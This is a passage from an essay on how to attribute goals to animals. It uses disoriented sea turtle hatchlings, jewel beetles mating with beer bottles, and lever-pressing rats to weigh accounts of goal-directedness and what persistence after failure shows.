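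Sea turtle hatchlings often go astray on their way to the water. In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) examined 1,048 nests in Florida from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36 per cent), the tracks of at least five hatchlings went astray. About 39 per cent of the stray hatchlings eventually reached the water, and 6 per cent reached roads and car parks.

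A turtle hatchling in a car park could be described as trying to reach the sea or as trying to reach the lowest horizon. The second description predicts its path better, so an observer taking the intentional stance might prefer it. But nothing can reach a horizon, so the description, taken literally, gives every hatchling a goal it will never reach. If the goal is instead to keep heading towards the horizon, the hatchling in the car park has been succeeding all along, and it is hard to see what went wrong.

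Hatchling turtles steer by the horizon only on the beach. In the water, they swim into the waves, which near the shore normally come from the open sea. Lohmann and Lohmann found that they did this even on days when it took them back towards land. Further out, hatchlings seem to switch to a magnetic compass and keep the heading they already have. The lowest horizon could be the goal of only the first stage, whereas the goal of reaching the open sea explains why all three belong together. This is roughly the kind of unity that Bennett requires of a goal. Still, the stages may be united only by turtles' evolutionary history. A hatchling that follows the waves back towards the beach shows no sign of noticing that it is losing the distance it had gained.

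Male jewel beetles in Western Australia sometimes mistake beer bottles for females. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In 1981 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two males land on a discarded beer bottle and try to mate with it, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that they then set out four bottles in the open, and that two of these attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted bottles in all, and all six stayed until the biologists removed them. One male held on while ants bit his genitals.

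In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggest that male beetles were attracted to beer bottles by the colour of the glass and by light reflecting from small bumps on it, which resembled the dimples on a female's back. The bottles were dry, so the males weren't drawn by beer. Years later, park rangers putting up road signs saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange equipment. A male's goal could therefore be to mate with a female, or merely to mount anything with the right appearance.

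The accounts of goals considered so far divide over these cases:

| What fixes the goal | Goose without an egg | Hatchling under street lamps | Beetle on a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome that present corrections serve | None, once the egg has gone | Heading for the lowest visible horizon | Staying on a large, shiny brown object |
| What would happen without the obstacle | The egg is in the nest | The hatchling is in the sea | The male mates with a female |
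| What the behaviour achieved for ancestors | Eggs back in the nest | Reaching the open sea | Mating with females |
| Success if the animal's beliefs were true | The egg is in the nest, if she believes it is still there | The sea, if it believes the sea is under the lights | Mating, if he believes the bottle is a female |

The bottom row depends on beliefs that nobody has independent evidence for. We could equally credit the beetle with a true belief about the bottle and a desire to mount it. The row about obstacles works only if we already know what counts as one. A street lamp seems an obvious obstacle, but it is less clear whether a beach has one when the land behind it happens to be lower than the horizon at sea. The hatchling's rule leads inland there even though it is working normally. Ancestry gives the most definite answer, because crawling towards low horizons survived by taking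 turtles to the sea. But reaching the sea may be only the function of the behaviour, just as safety from fish is probably the function of the plankton's descent into dim water.

The beetle's refusal to leave is some evidence that he wanted more than to mount something brown and shiny. He had done that as soon as he landed, yet he kept trying to insert his genitals, as though something that should have happened next had not. Perhaps mating normally ends with some signal from the female's body that glass can't provide. If so, his behaviour is directed at an outcome beyond mounting, though the signal might be much simpler than "I have mated with a female of my species".

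### Carrying on after failure

E. S. Russell treated continued effort as a sign of a goal, whereas psychologists treat lever pressing that doesn't change as a sign of habit. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Russell had in mind an animal that hasn't yet got what it wants, while the devaluation test is about an animal that has stopped wanting it. A rat pressing a lever for food should continue for a while when no pellet comes, but slow down if it no longer wants pellets.

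The less often an animal's lever presses have brought food, the longer it can reasonably keep pressing after the food stops. If one press in ten has been bringing a pellet, 20 empty presses in a row will happen by chance about 12 per cent of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5 per cent of the time. If only one press in 100 has been bringing a pellet, 50 empty presses in a row will happen about 61 per cent of the time. An observer who took 50 straight failures as proof that an animal didn't want food would therefore be wrong about animals that are used to failing.

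The animal must also be able to tell that it is failing for its persistence to count against its having the goal. A turtle hatchling crawling towards a car park has never seen the sea, and if the horizon is its only guide, it has no sign that it is going the wrong way. Its steady crawl is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't have the sea as its goal. But the crawl isn't evidence for that goal either, because a hatchling that merely followed low horizons would do the same.

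Persisting unchanged is stronger evidence that an animal lacks a goal when it has clear signs of failure, time to respond and something else it could do. The pigeon had all three and still went back to pecking, so it probably wasn't pecking to get food. The beetle is harder to judge. Ants were biting him, but an attempt can be painful without failing, and people put up with a good deal of pain for things they want. Before there were bottles in his habitat, a male that clung to anything resembling a female would nearly always have found one, so there would have been little selection for a way of checking.

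One could try something like outcome devaluation on the beetles by letting some males mate before offering them bottles. If they ignored the bottles while males that hadn't just mated still mounted them, that would suggest that mounting a bottle depends on the same drive as mating, and that mating can satisfy that drive. It wouldn't show that a male has any idea of a female beyond her colour and dimples. Testing that would require putting a female beside the bottle and seeing whether he ever switched to her.
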